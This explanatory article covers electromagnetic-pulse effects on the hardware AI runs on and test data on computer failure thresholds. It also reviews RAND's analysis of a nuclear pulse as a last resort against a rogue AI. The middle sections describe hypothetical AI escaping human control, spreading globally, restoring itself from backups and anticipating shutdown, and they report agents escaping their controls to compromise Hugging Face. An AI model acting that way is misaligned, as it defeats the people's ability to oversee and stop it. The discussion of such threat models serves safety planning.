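# Could non-electronic or hardened hardware protect AI from electromagnetic attack?

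## Electromagnetic attack and the hardware that AI runs on

An electromagnetic pulse is a short, intense burst of electric and magnetic fields. The fields induce unwanted voltages and currents in wires and circuits, which can make electronic equipment malfunction or break. Almost all artificial intelligence (AI) runs on electronic chips, so it shares this weakness with telephone exchanges, banks and power stations. Operators want AI services to keep running through an attack, while some analysts have considered using a pulse as a last resort against an AI system that no one can otherwise stop.

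A computer does not have to use electric currents, however. Engineers and scientists have built devices that compute with light, jets of fluid, strands of DNA or chemical reactions, though these devices differ enormously in what they can do. Another option is to put an ordinary computer inside a metal enclosure. Whether any of this would protect AI depends on how an electromagnetic pulse causes damage and which parts of an AI service it can reach.

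### Electronic attack and hacking

Electronic attack is the use of electromagnetic energy to disrupt or damage equipment. The term comes from the American military, which defines it more broadly. *Joint Electromagnetic Spectrum Operations* (2020), the Joint Chiefs of Staff's doctrine for all the US armed services, covers the use of electromagnetic energy, directed energy (concentrated beams) or missiles that home in on radar transmitters against people, facilities or equipment to weaken or destroy an enemy's ability to fight. This includes jamming radar and using microwave or pulse weapons. The 2020 doctrine renamed it "electromagnetic attack", but "electronic attack", the term in the earlier *JP 3-13.1*, remains common. Only the narrower meaning matters for a data centre, which has no radar to jam.

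Hacking works through software. The attacker feeds a machine instructions or data that make it do something its owner did not want, while its circuits work normally. The Joint Chiefs of Staff treat cyberspace operations as a separate mission area, but note that electromagnetic attack systems can also deliver data payloads in support of such operations, so the two can overlap. *Distinguishing Electromagnetic Attack from Offensive Cyberspace Actions*, by Olson, Catudal and colleagues (2024) at the Army Cyber Institute at West Point, contrasts risks limited by geography with risks limited by logic. An electromagnetic field affects whatever is within its range, regardless of software, while a malicious program affects any connected machine that runs the vulnerable software, on any continent.

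New hardware therefore does not by itself prevent hacking. If an optical computer replaced an electronic one but kept the same language model, website and administrator accounts, someone who stole an administrator's password could shut it down just as easily.

### Wide pulses and local ones

The pulse that could reach the most computers at once is the high-altitude electromagnetic pulse (HEMP), which comes from a nuclear explosion above the atmosphere. *The Early-Time (E1) High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse (HEMP)* (Savage, Gilbert and Radasky, 2010), a study of the danger to the American power grid, explains how it arises. The explosion releases gamma rays, which knock electrons loose from air molecules. The Earth's magnetic field bends the paths of these electrons in step, and they radiate much like the current in a transmitting antenna. A very strong, very short radio wave reaches the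 ground. The weapon's gamma rays, X-rays and neutrons, which could damage a computer made of DNA or living cells, do not.

The wave reaches every place with a line of sight to the explosion. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse Waveform Application Guide* (2023), one explosion high above the centre of the United States could expose most of the contiguous states and parts of Canada and Mexico. The strength of the field varies widely within the exposed area. In a sample calculation by Savage and colleagues, the peak field averaged over the exposed area was about a tenth of the highest value.

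Physicists divide a HEMP into three parts by time. E1, the pulse from the gamma rays, rises in a few nanoseconds (billionths of a second) and ends within about a microsecond. E2 begins as the weak tail of E1 and continues with a signal from neutrons that strike the atmosphere. Its effects resemble those of nearby lightning. Morrow-Jones (2019), in *Nominal High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse (HEMP) Waveforms*, attributes E3 to debris from the explosion pushing against the Earth's magnetic field, and to hot, electrically charged air rising through that field. E3 is a slow disturbance that lasts seconds to minutes and drives currents through long power lines.

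There is little direct evidence of what a HEMP does to equipment. The United States and the Soviet Union set off a few high-altitude nuclear explosions in 1962. One American test caused malfunctions and damage in Hawaii, about 1,400 km away, and the Soviet tests damaged long lines, diesel generators and radar systems. But Hawaii's equipment then consisted largely of vacuum tubes and bulky electromechanical relays, so the effects on a modern data centre have to be inferred from theory, computer models and laboratory pulse tests.

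Intentional electromagnetic interference (IEMI) does not require a nuclear weapon. Radasky and Savage (2010), in *Intentional Electromagnetic Interference (IEMI) and Its Impact on the U.S. Power Grid*, use the term for intense fields that come from a repeatable, non-explosive generator and are directed at a target by an antenna. The threat is local because, well away from the antenna, the field's strength is inversely proportional to distance, so equipment ten times as far away is exposed to a tenth of the field. The source of a HEMP, by contrast, is a region of the atmosphere hundreds of kilometres across. IEMI also tends to use higher frequencies than E1. Experimenters have found the most trouble between 0.3 and 3 GHz, where wavelengths run from a metre down to ten centimetres, about the dimensions of computers and their cables. In 2010 Radasky and Savage knew of several accounts of such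 devices being used against civilian systems, but of no convincing documentation for any of them.

A second data centre in another city protects well against IEMI but poorly against HEMP, because the same pulse may reach both sites. Engineers call the loss of several supposedly separate systems from one event a common-cause failure.

### How a field becomes a voltage

Coupling is the process by which a field produces voltages and currents in wires and circuits. An electric field pushes the free charges in a conductor along it, and a changing magnetic field drives a current around any closed loop. For a conductor much shorter than the wavelengths in the pulse, a rough estimate will do:

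V ≈ E × ℓ

Here V is the voltage, E is the field in volts per metre and ℓ is the effective length, roughly the length of conductor that lies along the field. The standard E1 pulse of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) peaks at 50,000 volts per metre. Across 1 cm that gives 500 volts, far more than the few volts that digital circuits normally run on. Savage and colleagues calculate about 5,000 volts for 10 cm.

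By the same arithmetic, a wire one micrometre long inside a chip would collect only 0.05 volts. Circuit boards, power leads and network cables are long enough to collect far more, and they carry it to the chip. Cables outside the case are a particular concern because they can be long and may be unshielded. In one sample calculation by Savage and colleagues, the current in a 100-metre overhead wire reached hundreds of amperes.

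The formula gives something close to a worst case. A conductor at right angles to the field picks up little voltage, a metal case weakens the field inside it, and protective components may divert the surge. For E1, the voltage also changes little once a line is longer than about a kilometre. The estimate is even rougher for IEMI, because a cable or case can resonate at particular frequencies.

The table applies the formula to the three parts of a HEMP. It uses the fields that the U.S. Department of Energy recommends for assessing vulnerability, which represent the worst places on the ground, not the whole exposed area. Each voltage is based on the higher field in its row.

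| Part | Time scale | Peak field, existing threats | Peak field, possible future threats | Voltage across 1 cm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | Rises in 2.5 nanoseconds; 23 nanoseconds wide | 25,000 V/m | 50,000 V/m | 500 V |
| E2 | 693 microseconds wide | 50 V/m | 100 V/m | 1 V |
| E3 | Seconds to minutes | 0.04 V/m | 0.08 V/m | 0.0008 V |

E3 does not itself harm a circuit board. But a field of 0.08 volts per metre adds up to 8,000 volts along 100 km of power line, and the resulting current can overheat large transformers or bring down a region's grid. A computer undamaged by the pulse could still lose its electricity supply.

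An enclosure's shielding effectiveness measures how much it weakens a field, in decibels (dB). It equals 20 times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of the field outside to the field inside, so every 20 dB divides the field by ten. A 60 dB enclosure would reduce a field of 50,000 volts per metre to 50 volts per metre, and a 1 cm conductor inside would pick up half a volt.

### A strong field with little energy

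The figure of 50,000 volts per metre suggests something that would burn whatever it touched. It would not, because the pulse is so short. The power that a radio wave carries through each square metre is E²/377, where 377 ohms is a constant of empty space. For the IEC pulse:

50,000² ÷ 377 ≈ 6.6 million watts per square metre

That is the power at the peak. The energy depends on how long the power lasts, and the IEC waveform allows an exact check. With t in seconds, the field is

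E(t) = 1.3 × 50,000 × (e^(−40,000,000 t) − e^(−600,000,000 t))

The second term makes the field rise quickly and the first makes it fall more slowly. Squaring this expression, integrating over time and dividing by 377 gives 0.114 joules per square metre, which agrees with the 0.115 that Savage and colleagues list. They compare this to a 10-kilowatt FM radio station a mile away, which delivers the same energy about every three minutes. They also add up all the E1 energy over an exposed region of nearly three million square kilometres and get about 1,460 kilowatt-hours, or 53 days of electricity for a typical American household.

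Heating is therefore a negligible threat to most materials. If a cubic centimetre of water absorbed all the energy that fell on one of its faces, it would warm by about three millionths of a degree. The field is also too weak to make a spark in open air, which takes roughly 3 million volts per metre. The danger to electronics comes from conductors, which gather voltage over centimetres or metres and can apply it across a transistor layer only a few nanometres thick. One volt across one nanometre is a field of a billion volts per metre, and insulating layers in chips fail at around that strength. An all-dielectric part, made only of non-conducting materials, has no free charges to gather the voltage. This is the physical argument for computing with something other than electric currents, and it applies only to the extent that the device has no wires.

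An electromagnetic attack can upset electronics or damage them. Upset is a malfunction that a reset fixes. The E1 pulse lasts for many processor clock cycles (46 at 2 GHz), so false signals can arrive on many wires at once and corrupt data or halt a program. Damage is a failure that needs repair or replacement, such as a burnt-out junction. Upset can lead to damage, because in a machine that is switched on, a small surge may open a path across the machine's own power supply, and current from the supply then burns out the part. Savage and colleagues also warn that a fault may stay hidden until someone needs the function it affects, which can be worse than an obvious breakdown. The field strengths at which computers fail have to be measured, and they vary with the machine and its cabling.

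### What an AI service needs

A chatbot depends on at least six layers of equipment. Processors do the arithmetic; for large models these are usually graphics processors or similar chips. Memory holds the model and the text of the conversation. Circuit boards connect the processors to the memory and carry converters that lower the supply voltage to the one volt or so that a modern chip needs. A network connects the boards to one another and the data centre to its users. Much of that network is glass fibre, but an electronic unit at each end of a fibre turns electrical signals into light or light into electrical signals, which is called opto-electronic conversion.

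The power layer runs from the grid through transformers and battery-backed supplies to the boards, usually with diesel generators in reserve. Cooling requires pumps, fans and the electronic controllers that run them. Without cooling, heavily loaded chips must soon slow down or switch off.

The service stops if any of these layers stops, and the layers are vulnerable in different ways. Power and network equipment has the longest conductors, while processors and memory have the most delicate junctions. E3 would enter through the grid. The U.S. Department of Energy notes that uninterruptible power supplies, which data centres rely on during a blackout, may be prone to disruption or damage when a disturbed grid feeds them a distorted voltage. An optical processor replaces only part of one layer, so the service would still be vulnerable through the processor's lasers, memory and pumps if they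 drew current from the same electrical supply.

### Substrate and the yardstick model

The physical system that carries out a computation is called its substrate. Today's AI runs on silicon chips, whose transistors switch electric currents, but a trained model could run on a different substrate. A language model is a long list of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure for combining them with the input, which mostly consists of multiplying inputs by weights and adding the products. With inputs 3 and 4 and weights 2 and −1, the sum is 3 × 2 + 4 × (−1) = 2, whether the machine represents the numbers by voltages, the brightness of light or beads on an abacus. Any machine that performs the same arithmetic in the same order and with the same precision produces the same output.

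In practice the machine must also have room for the weights, be accurate enough that errors do not build up from one layer of the network to the next, and finish in reasonable time. These requirements rule out many machines. To show how many, this section uses a language model with 8 billion parameters as a yardstick. It is small by present standards and fits on a single good graphics card. Two numbers describe its hardware requirements.

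The model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For each token, nearly all of its 8 billion parameters take part in one multiplication and one addition each, for a total of about 16 billion operations. This excludes the work of relating each token to the earlier text, which grows with the length of the conversation. A clerk with an abacus, doing one operation a second, would need about 500 years to produce one token.

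The other number is how much storage the parameters need. Engineers commonly keep each parameter as a 16-bit number, which takes two bytes, so 8 billion parameters occupy 16 gigabytes (GB), or 128 billion bits. Using fewer bits per parameter saves space but often makes the model somewhat less accurate. At four bits each, the parameters would fit in 4 GB.

At 20 tokens a second, a comfortable reading pace, the model needs 320 billion operations a second. If it serves one user at a time, an ordinary computer must also read all 16 GB of weights for every token, or 320 GB a second. Even a device that multiplies extremely fast can't run the model if it can't store the weights or fetch them in time.

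## RAND's study of a nuclear pulse as a last resort against rogue AI

A government that lost control of an AI system might try to destroy the chips it ran on with a HEMP. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND paper, compares this with two other extreme measures: shutting down the global internet, and releasing specialised AI programs that would compete with the rogue AI for computers or delete it from them. Vermeer doubted that any of the three would work reliably. He thought a HEMP would be viable only if four assumptions all held, and that this might be extremely unlikely.

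### The AI in Vermeer's scenario

Vermeer uses "rogue AI" to mean a system that operates outside human control in ways that neither its developers nor its users intended. He considers only the worst case, in which the AI is closely integrated with important systems, can act in the physical world as well as online, and can keep running without human maintainers. Its goals lead it to threaten people on a large scale. It has spread across the world or is about to, and the authorities have concluded that it poses an imminent and catastrophic threat to human well-being and to the continuity of the US government.

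That last condition assumes a lot. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), a RAND report that Vermeer co-wrote, describes four runs of an exercise in which participants played senior US security officials during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They had to work out what the attack meant for national security as well as recommend a response. Vermeer's later paper assumes that the diagnosis has already been made.

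Vermeer chose measures that could reach the whole world and that the United States could carry out alone and at short notice. He left out high-power microwave weapons and physical strikes on power or computing infrastructure because, after what he calls a cursory examination, he judged them hard to scale globally. An attacker would need a microwave weapon near every target. He also left out cutting the power to data centres because it is a local measure. Where the authorities can identify specific targets, though, he expects local measures to be better than a HEMP.

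### Whether enough electronics would fail

The first of the four assumptions is that a HEMP at its peak strength would damage or disrupt enough electronic infrastructure. Vermeer concentrates on E1. Most computers are indoors, where the building provides some shielding. He cites official US guidelines that rate a windowless building with metal siding at 20 dB, and masonry or concrete somewhat lower. At 20 dB, the 500 volts that E1 could induce in a centimetre of conductor would fall to 50, which is still too much for the computers to be safe. Many devices also have protection against static electricity, which might absorb part of the surge, though how much varies widely.

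Vermeer sees no practical way to settle the question without setting off a real HEMP. That seems a little too pessimistic, since laboratories can measure the field strength at which a particular computer fails. But they cannot expose a whole region of buildings, cables and power lines at once, and Vermeer gives no measurements from an actual data centre.

The electricity grid may be an easier target. Vermeer notes that even if the chips survived, a HEMP could disrupt transmission and distribution and deprive the AI of power. He treats E3, the slow part of the pulse, mainly as a source of harm to people and leaves its possible use against AI to future work. This gap is significant because losing the grid might stop a data centre more dependably than E1 would, at least once the backup generators ran out of fuel, though it would also do people the most harm.

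### Counting the explosions

The second assumption is that the United States would have enough suitable weapons and the means to deliver them. One very high explosion could expose most of the contiguous states, but a lower one produces a stronger field over a smaller area. Vermeer looks for fields above 37,500 volts per metre, which is 75% of the peak. He estimates from a figure in the study by Savage and colleagues that one explosion would produce such fields over roughly 100,000 square kilometres, about the area of Iceland.

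He concludes that covering the contiguous United States would take 50 to 100 explosions. He does not show the division, but with an area of about 8 million square kilometres it comes to:

8,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 80

For a global attack he supposes, as an "extreme notional example", that the pulses would have to cover a tenth of the Earth's 150 million square kilometres of land:

0.1 × 150,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 150

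Both estimates are rough because they depend on an area that Vermeer read off a graph and assume that the exposed areas fit together without gaps or overlap. Circles must overlap to leave no gaps, which adds at least a fifth to the number of explosions needed. The 80 explosions would become about 97 and the 150 about 181.

The choice of 75% matters more. It does not correspond to any measured level at which computers fail, and Vermeer acknowledges that fewer explosions would be needed if weaker fields were enough. The table shows how much the number of explosions changes. Its last row uses an area of a million square kilometres per explosion, which Vermeer says a single explosion could affect at some strength, mostly at less than half the peak.

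| Land to cover | Area per explosion | Explosions |
|---|---|---|
| Contiguous United States | 100,000 km² | 80 |
| A tenth of the Earth's land | 100,000 km² | 150 |
| All of the Earth's land | 100,000 km² | 1,500 |
| A tenth of the Earth's land, weak fields accepted | 1,000,000 km² | 15 |

The tenth is arbitrary too, and covering it would be enough only if it contained nearly all the computers the AI could use. Data centres tend to cluster, so someone with a complete list of them might need to cover much less. But an AI that had spread to ordinary computers could be running almost anywhere.

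The peak field of the pulse levels off at around 50,000 volts per metre however powerful the weapon is, so more explosions widen the coverage without making the pulse much stronger. If walls and surge protection keep computers working at that strength, 1,500 explosions would achieve little more than 150. The explosions would also have to be spaced out in time, because each one ionises the atmosphere and the next would not work properly until the atmosphere recovered. Vermeer does not know how long that takes, but even a short delay might matter against an adversary that could react within seconds.

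Vermeer assumes that the United States could find enough weapons for a short list of targets, such as all the data centres in one country. But he points out that authorities with such a list could instead cut the power to a cluster of data centres or to a region. The case for a HEMP is strongest when nobody knows where the AI is running, but an attack would then also need the most weapons.

### Harm to people and the risk of nuclear war

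*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes the more general problem with relying on an off switch. People must identify the dangerous activity in time, trace it to components they can reach, and interrupt it without creating a greater hazard. A HEMP reduces the need to trace the AI but creates an enormous hazard.

Vermeer's third assumption is that the pulse would hurt the AI's ability to achieve its objectives more than it would hurt humanity's efforts to survive. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 436*, a newsletter on AI research, expects a large HEMP to cause mass death as health and food systems break down. The survivors would also need computers, telecommunications and electricity to deal with what remained of the AI. Vermeer warns that the AI might still have shielded robots that the pulse had hardly affected, or might restore its capabilities from backups, which could leave it better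 placed than the people who launched the attack.

An AI's chance of recovering from the pulse depends on whether it can function without human maintainers. A backup needs a working computer and a power supply to run. If the AI still relied on people to repair machines, deliver fuel and manufacture chips, the collapse of the economy would harm it too. If it could do all this itself, the pulse might be only a temporary setback.

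Vermeer closes by suggesting that a HEMP be kept as an absolute last resort, especially against an AI with a strong physical presence. This is hard to reconcile with his example of shielded robots as something that might survive. The advice makes sense only if most of the AI's robots are unshielded.

The fourth assumption is that other nuclear powers would not retaliate. An American HEMP attack would look to them like the start of a nuclear war, and Vermeer thinks they might respond in kind unless the United States had credibly communicated its intentions beforehand. Clark adds that a country might strike first if it saw the attack coming. Having to reassure other countries first undermines one of the reasons for considering a HEMP, that the United States could use it quickly and without lengthy negotiations. Limiting the attack to American territory might reduce the danger, but it would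 leave copies of the AI abroad untouched, and the pulse from a high-altitude explosion would still reach Canada and Mexico.

### Replies to the paper

The published replies mostly accept Vermeer's analysis. Clark goes further, calling a HEMP unviable because of the harm it would cause, and infers that humanity would probably lose a fight with a powerful AI at present. In *How to kill a rogue AI*, a Vox article, Keating (2026) quotes Vermeer as saying that against a malevolent, globally distributed AI "We have only bad options left to us." Vermeer told him that an AI catastrophe on the scale of extinction was improbable, but that lesser losses of control were likely enough to justify preparation. Nate Soares, an AI researcher and co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, told Keating by email that he broadly agreed with Vermeer's conclusions, though he was even more sceptical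 about using one AI to control another. Both Clark and Keating repeat the estimate of 50 to 100 explosions without checking it.

Keating identifies an assumption missing from Vermeer's four, that people would still control their governments and military command systems. An AI capable enough to justify a HEMP might already have interfered with the communications needed to order one. It might also anticipate the attack, since the options are public.

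Gruetzemacher (2026), who peer-reviewed Vermeer's paper, has since proposed a scale of responses in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, from closer monitoring to deliberately shutting down power and production. He distinguishes containing an AI from eliminating it. An AI that has only been contained may start again if power returns while dormant copies remain on scattered devices. The same could happen after a HEMP, which would not erase the data on every device it switched off.

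### Two interests in resilience

Companies and governments that depend on AI want it to survive an attack. In another RAND paper, *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) argues that resilience should be a core element of national AI strategy. A hospital or power company that relies on an AI service would want to avoid an outage caused by a pulse as much as any other outage.

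People who worry about losing control of AI have the opposite concern, that there will be no way left to shut it down. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, want governments to be able to coordinate a halt to dangerous AI work. They propose tracking AI chips, concentrating them in registered data centres and possibly building kill switches into the chips. An online forum post by voyantvoid asks whether AI chips should have long cables attached to make them more susceptible to a HEMP. This might be cheaper than a built-in kill switch, but anyone else with a suitable pulse weapon could exploit the same weakness, and the rest of Vermeer's objections would still apply.

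The two interests conflict less than they seem to, because a shielded data centre can still have an off switch and its operator can still cut the power. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes several ways to stop an AI without a pulse. After a group of its agents escaped their controls and compromised the AI platform Hugging Face, OpenAI began requiring staff who receive an alert to pause the suspicious activity unless they can identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. A think tank has proposed chips that run only with valid authorisation. None of these methods requires hardware that a pulse could damage, but they do require the people in charge to be willing and able to use them. Pulse-proof hardware would matter most where the operator refused to cooperate or had lost control of the site.

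The effect of greater resilience also depends on whose equipment gains it. Gruetzemacher recommends strengthening food supplies, pharmaceutical supply chains and the power system so that leaders would be more willing to authorise a drastic shutdown if they needed one. Protecting a water plant from a pulse would thus make Vermeer's third assumption easier to satisfy, while protecting an AI data centre would make it harder. A sturdier power grid would have both effects, because water plants and data centres both rely on it.

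Some strategists want AI projects to remain vulnerable to rival states. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose a form of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction. As Barnett and colleagues summarise it, states would threaten to sabotage one another's projects to prevent the development of destabilising AI, and would restrict access to chips and model weights to keep the technology from rogue actors. The sabotage would target a particular project before a dangerous system had spread, so it would not need the global reach that Vermeer looks for. But a threatened state might hide or harden its data centres, and a rival that had issued an ultimatum would then have to back down or attack what might be a nuclear power. Shielding would protect the data centres from a pulse, but not from a cyberattack or a bomb.

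## What pulse tests on computers have shown

Vermeer's first assumption was that a HEMP would disable enough electronics to matter. Whether it would depends on the field strengths at which equipment fails. Engineers have learned about these from a few nuclear explosions in 1962, and since then from laboratory tests on personal computers, network equipment and power grid controls.

### The nuclear tests of 1962

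On the night of 8 July 1962, in a test called Starfish Prime, the United States exploded a nuclear weapon of a little over a megaton about 400 km above Johnston Atoll in the Pacific. In Hawaii, 1,400 km away, burglar alarms and air-raid sirens went off, some street lights went out and others came on. Savage and colleagues add that the test damaged a radio transmitter and knocked out a microwave communications link. These effects were not a planned experiment. According to IEC's *Electromagnetic compatibility (EMC)* (2002), a technical report on high-altitude electromagnetic pulse (HEMP) and civil equipment, people noticed the faults and analysts later tied them to the test.

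The street lights are the best-documented case. About 30 strings of them reportedly failed at once. In 1989 Charles Vittitoe of Sandia National Laboratories analysed the pulse's effect on one of the circuits. He estimated a peak field of 5.6 kilovolts per metre (kV/m), about a ninth of the peak of the IEC's standard pulse. The lights normally ran on 6.6 amperes, and he expected a protective part to start failing at 14. He calculated that the pulse would have produced 140 amperes. Even so, only some of Hawaii's lighting circuits failed. According to the IEC report, this was because the circuits ran in many different directions relative to the field, so the currents in them varied greatly.

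Later that year the Soviet Union carried out three high-altitude tests over Kazakhstan. Most public information about the damage comes from a 1994 talk by Vladimir Loborev. A long overhead communication line failed, as did a buried one more than 600 km from the point below the explosion. Insulators on power lines broke down, and some of the lines fell. Diesel generators and antenna systems also failed. Savage and colleagues attribute the communication line failures partly to the later, slower parts of the pulse and the rest to E1. The generator failures are the most worrying for a data centre, which would need its own generators if the grid went down.

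These tests leave little doubt that a pulse can break equipment hundreds of kilometres away, especially equipment with long wires. They provide almost no evidence about modern chips, because no computer appears among the reported failures.

### Twelve bare computers

In *Susceptibility of personal computer systems to electromagnetic pulses with double exponential character*, Camp and Garbe (2004) reported tests on twelve PCs that spanned about two decades of development. They did the work at the University of Hannover for a research institute of the German armed forces. The oldest PC had a 5 MHz Intel 8088 processor with 28,000 transistors, and the newest had a 500 MHz Pentium III with 28 million.

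The researchers stripped each computer down to its main circuit board, processor, memory and a battery supply, with no case or external cables. They put it in a waveguide, a metal structure that carries a pulse past the object under test, and watched a card of coloured lights that showed whether the computer was still working. The computers ran a simple version of DOS, so that a crash was unlikely to be caused by a complicated operating system.

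The researchers measured the failure rate, the fraction of pulses that caused an upset, at each field strength. It rose from zero below a certain field to 100% above a higher one. They defined the threshold as the field at which the failure rate reached 5% of its maximum. In three machines tested while running different programs, the threshold was between about 1.5 and 3 kV/m. It depended little on what the program was doing, and in two machines the amount of memory had almost no effect on it.

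The newer PCs malfunctioned at much lower field strengths than the old ones. Camp and Garbe attribute this to faster clocks, more transistors and smaller chip features. That is plausible, but all three changed together from one generation to the next, as did the mainboards, and twelve machines are too few to separate the causes.

Camp and Garbe then took two PCs and raised the field until something broke. After each failure they moved the components one by one into an identical working computer to find out which were dead. The mainboards failed at about one-twentieth of the field that destroyed the processor, the memory or the BIOS chip, which holds the start-up software. The mainboards probably failed at a lower field because their much longer conductors pick up more voltage, even though the processor has by far the most delicate structures. Camp and Garbe treated each board as a single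 component, so they did not identify which part of it failed.

Even if an optical processor were completely immune to the pulse, a computer that used it with one of these mainboards would still break at the same field as before, because the board fails before the processor. To improve the computer's resistance, the designer would also have to replace or protect the board, including its power circuits and its connections to memory. Two PCs are a small sample, and a modern server board may respond differently, but the same reasoning applies to any machine in which the board fails first.

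### Fields and voltages that cause failure

Radasky and Savage, of the engineering firm Metatech, reviewed about a decade of tests by several laboratories. The results depend on how the energy is spread over frequency. In narrowband tests, which put nearly all the energy at one frequency, modern electronics suffered serious upsets from about 0.3 kV/m at 400 MHz and 0.5 kV/m at 1 GHz, and higher frequencies required stronger fields. In wideband tests, which use a short pulse containing many frequencies, upsets began near 2 kV/m, in line with what Camp and Garbe found, and damage began near 5 kV/m. A field only two or three times as strong as one that forces a restart may therefore destroy the machine.

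Faults can appear below these levels. Kasmi, Lopes-Esteves and Renard, of the French government's information security agency, exposed a Pentium IV PC to repeated bursts of 0.25 to 0.3 kV/m and read its error logs (*Automation of the Immunity testing of COTS computers*, 2014). USB devices kept disconnecting and reconnecting, and the keyboard port received codes that matched no key. The reported processor temperature fluctuated widely, then returned to 45°C once the bursts stopped. They note that a computer switches itself off when this reading reaches a critical value. A false signal on one sensor wire could therefore shut down a machine whose processor was working normally.

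Radasky and Savage also describe tests in which Metatech sent pulses directly into the wires of equipment from electricity substations. Two old electromechanical relays, which use moving parts to protect power lines, survived 8 kV with only minor arcing. A modern electronic relay malfunctioned when 3.2 kV entered its serial port, and the engineers had to turn it off and on again. The relay was well built and none of the fast pulses damaged it, but longer pulses of only a few hundred volts did, through one of its ports.

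Metatech's engineers tested a PC and a small network switch in the same way. The PC's network connections stopped working at 4.5 to 5 kV and recovered after a restart, while its serial port died at 750 volts. Its power input was undamaged at 8 kV. The switch failed at 2 to 2.5 kV, and all eight of its ports stopped communicating even though the pulse had entered only one. AI clusters rely on much larger switches, and many of their links are glass fibre, which would not carry the pulse. But a surge on one copper cable might disconnect more machines than the one it connects to the switch.

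### Whether newer computers are more fragile

Camp and Garbe's results imply that a present-day computer would be very fragile. Radasky and Savage give some evidence against this. They write that computers begin to malfunction in narrowband fields of about 0.03 kV/m, but that newer, faster PCs withstand about 0.3 kV/m. But in the same report, they also list the growing vulnerability of dense, fast, low-voltage systems as a reason for concern.

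The two sets of results do not strictly conflict, because Camp and Garbe applied short pulses to bare boards, while the tougher PCs were exposed to a steady frequency. Chips may also have become more delicate while the cases and filters around them have improved. Radasky and Savage say that the quality of the enclosure makes a large difference.

More recent machines did even better in tests at the Military University of Technology in Warsaw. In *Susceptibility of IT Devices to HPM Pulse*, Przesmycki and Wnuk (2018) exposed eight notebooks made in 2015 and 2016, in their cases, to microwave pulses. None failed at 10 kV/m. At 30 kV/m each failed in two or three of its five trials, and at 80 kV/m they all failed every time. Two Wi-Fi routers failed in nine of ten trials at 10 kV/m. These results need some caution because the paper's closing list gives notebooks an immunity level of 180 kV/m,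 which doesn't match its own table. The experimenters also checked each device after the exposure, so they may have missed brief malfunctions that Camp and Garbe would have counted.

Przesmycki and Wnuk conclude that newer storage devices are tougher than older ones. Their results support this for hard disks but not for USB flash drives. A 20 GB hard disk began to fail at 60 kV/m, while a 1 TB disk still worked at 120 kV/m. Larger flash drives, however, failed more often than smaller ones at the strongest field. Storage generally survived well, and four SD memory cards kept their files at 320 kV/m, the highest field in the test. A model's weights might therefore survive a pulse that disabled every computer in the building.

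### The dispute over the power grid

Data centres also need the grid, and the test results on it are openly disputed. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a non-profit organisation, spent three years studying what a HEMP would do to the American transmission system, combining laboratory tests with pulse scenarios from Los Alamos National Laboratory. According to Power Magazine, EPRI (2019) concluded that a HEMP could damage electronics and might cause a regional voltage collapse. It found no support for the idea of a nationwide blackout lasting months or years.

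OTH Journal published a rebuttal from members of the Electromagnetic Defense Task Force, a group drawn from the military, government, academia and industry. Their most concrete objection concerns protective relays. EPRI's relays malfunctioned when engineers injected 15 to 80 kV, but in tests by a congressional commission on EMP, relays had malfunctioned or broken at 3 to 5 kV. EPRI did not name its relay models, so outsiders can't tell whether it happened to choose sturdy ones.

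The critics also thought EPRI had made the pulse too weak. EPRI used a peak of about 35 volts per kilometre for E3, while the critics preferred the commission's figure of 85. The U.S. Department of Energy's later guide recommends 40 for existing threats and 80 for possible future ones, so the disagreement is partly about which threat to plan for.

EPRI and the task force disagreed about how serious a given number of failures would be. EPRI estimated that a pulse might damage or disrupt relays at about 5% of the line terminals in a large regional grid, or 15% with a scaled-up pulse. It regarded 5% as a moderate concern. The task force replied that the 2003 blackout, which left some 50 million people without power, had begun with overgrown trees touching power lines.

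The critics note that electricity companies fund EPRI, whose members account for about 90% of US electricity, according to its *Written Testimony* to the US Senate. This funding is a reason to check EPRI's work, but it doesn't explain a fivefold difference in voltage. EPRI didn't claim to have settled the matter either. In EPRI Journal's *New EPRI Research Outlines Possible Impacts and How to Protect Against Them*, EPRI technical expert Randy Horton stressed that the study covered only the transmission system, whereas a HEMP "would hit everything".

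Tests by the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency may explain part of the difference. Rooney, Bollen and colleagues (2020), in *Testing Protective Relays and Power Generation Control Systems to HEMP*, mounted three models of relay in open racks, with only a battery power line connected, and exposed them to fields of 74 to 90 kV/m, well above the IEC's standard pulse. Two models showed no reaction, and the display froze on one sample of the third. The team then injected currents into the relays' other wires, up to the levels in an American military standard, and all three models malfunctioned or broke when unprotected. So a relay can seem almost invulnerable or quite fragile depending on how the pulse gets in. The 3.2 kV upset in Metatech's tests, part of the commission's programme, came through a serial port, and a pulse into a different terminal might have given a very different figure.

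Rooney and colleagues found that with surge protectors on the wires but no shielded enclosure, two of the three relay models survived the highest current and the third withstood more than five times as much as before. They also found that a relay did not respond to surges shorter than about four milliseconds. E1 is thousands of times shorter, so a pulse too weak to upset the relay should not make it disconnect a healthy line. This makes a cascade of false trips less likely, but it does not help if the pulse breaks the relay.

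A regional collapse, which EPRI itself considers possible, would be enough to put the data centres in that region on their backup generators.

### Cases, cables, buildings and orientation

The fields in the table differ by a factor of several hundred. Much of this difference comes from how the experimenters set up their tests.

| Equipment | Exposure | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentium IV PC | Repeated bursts | Data errors and false readings at 0.25–0.3 kV/m | Kasmi and colleagues |
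| Modern electronics, various | Narrowband | Upset from 0.3 kV/m | Radasky and Savage |
| Three bare PCs | Short pulse | Upset at 1.5–3 kV/m | Camp and Garbe |
| Commercial electronics, various | Short pulse | Upset near 2 kV/m, damage near 5 kV/m | Radasky and Savage |
| Eight notebooks | Short pulse | No failures at 10 kV/m, some at 30 kV/m | Przesmycki and Wnuk |
| Three models of relay in open racks | E1-type pulse | One frozen display at 74–90 kV/m | Rooney and colleagues |

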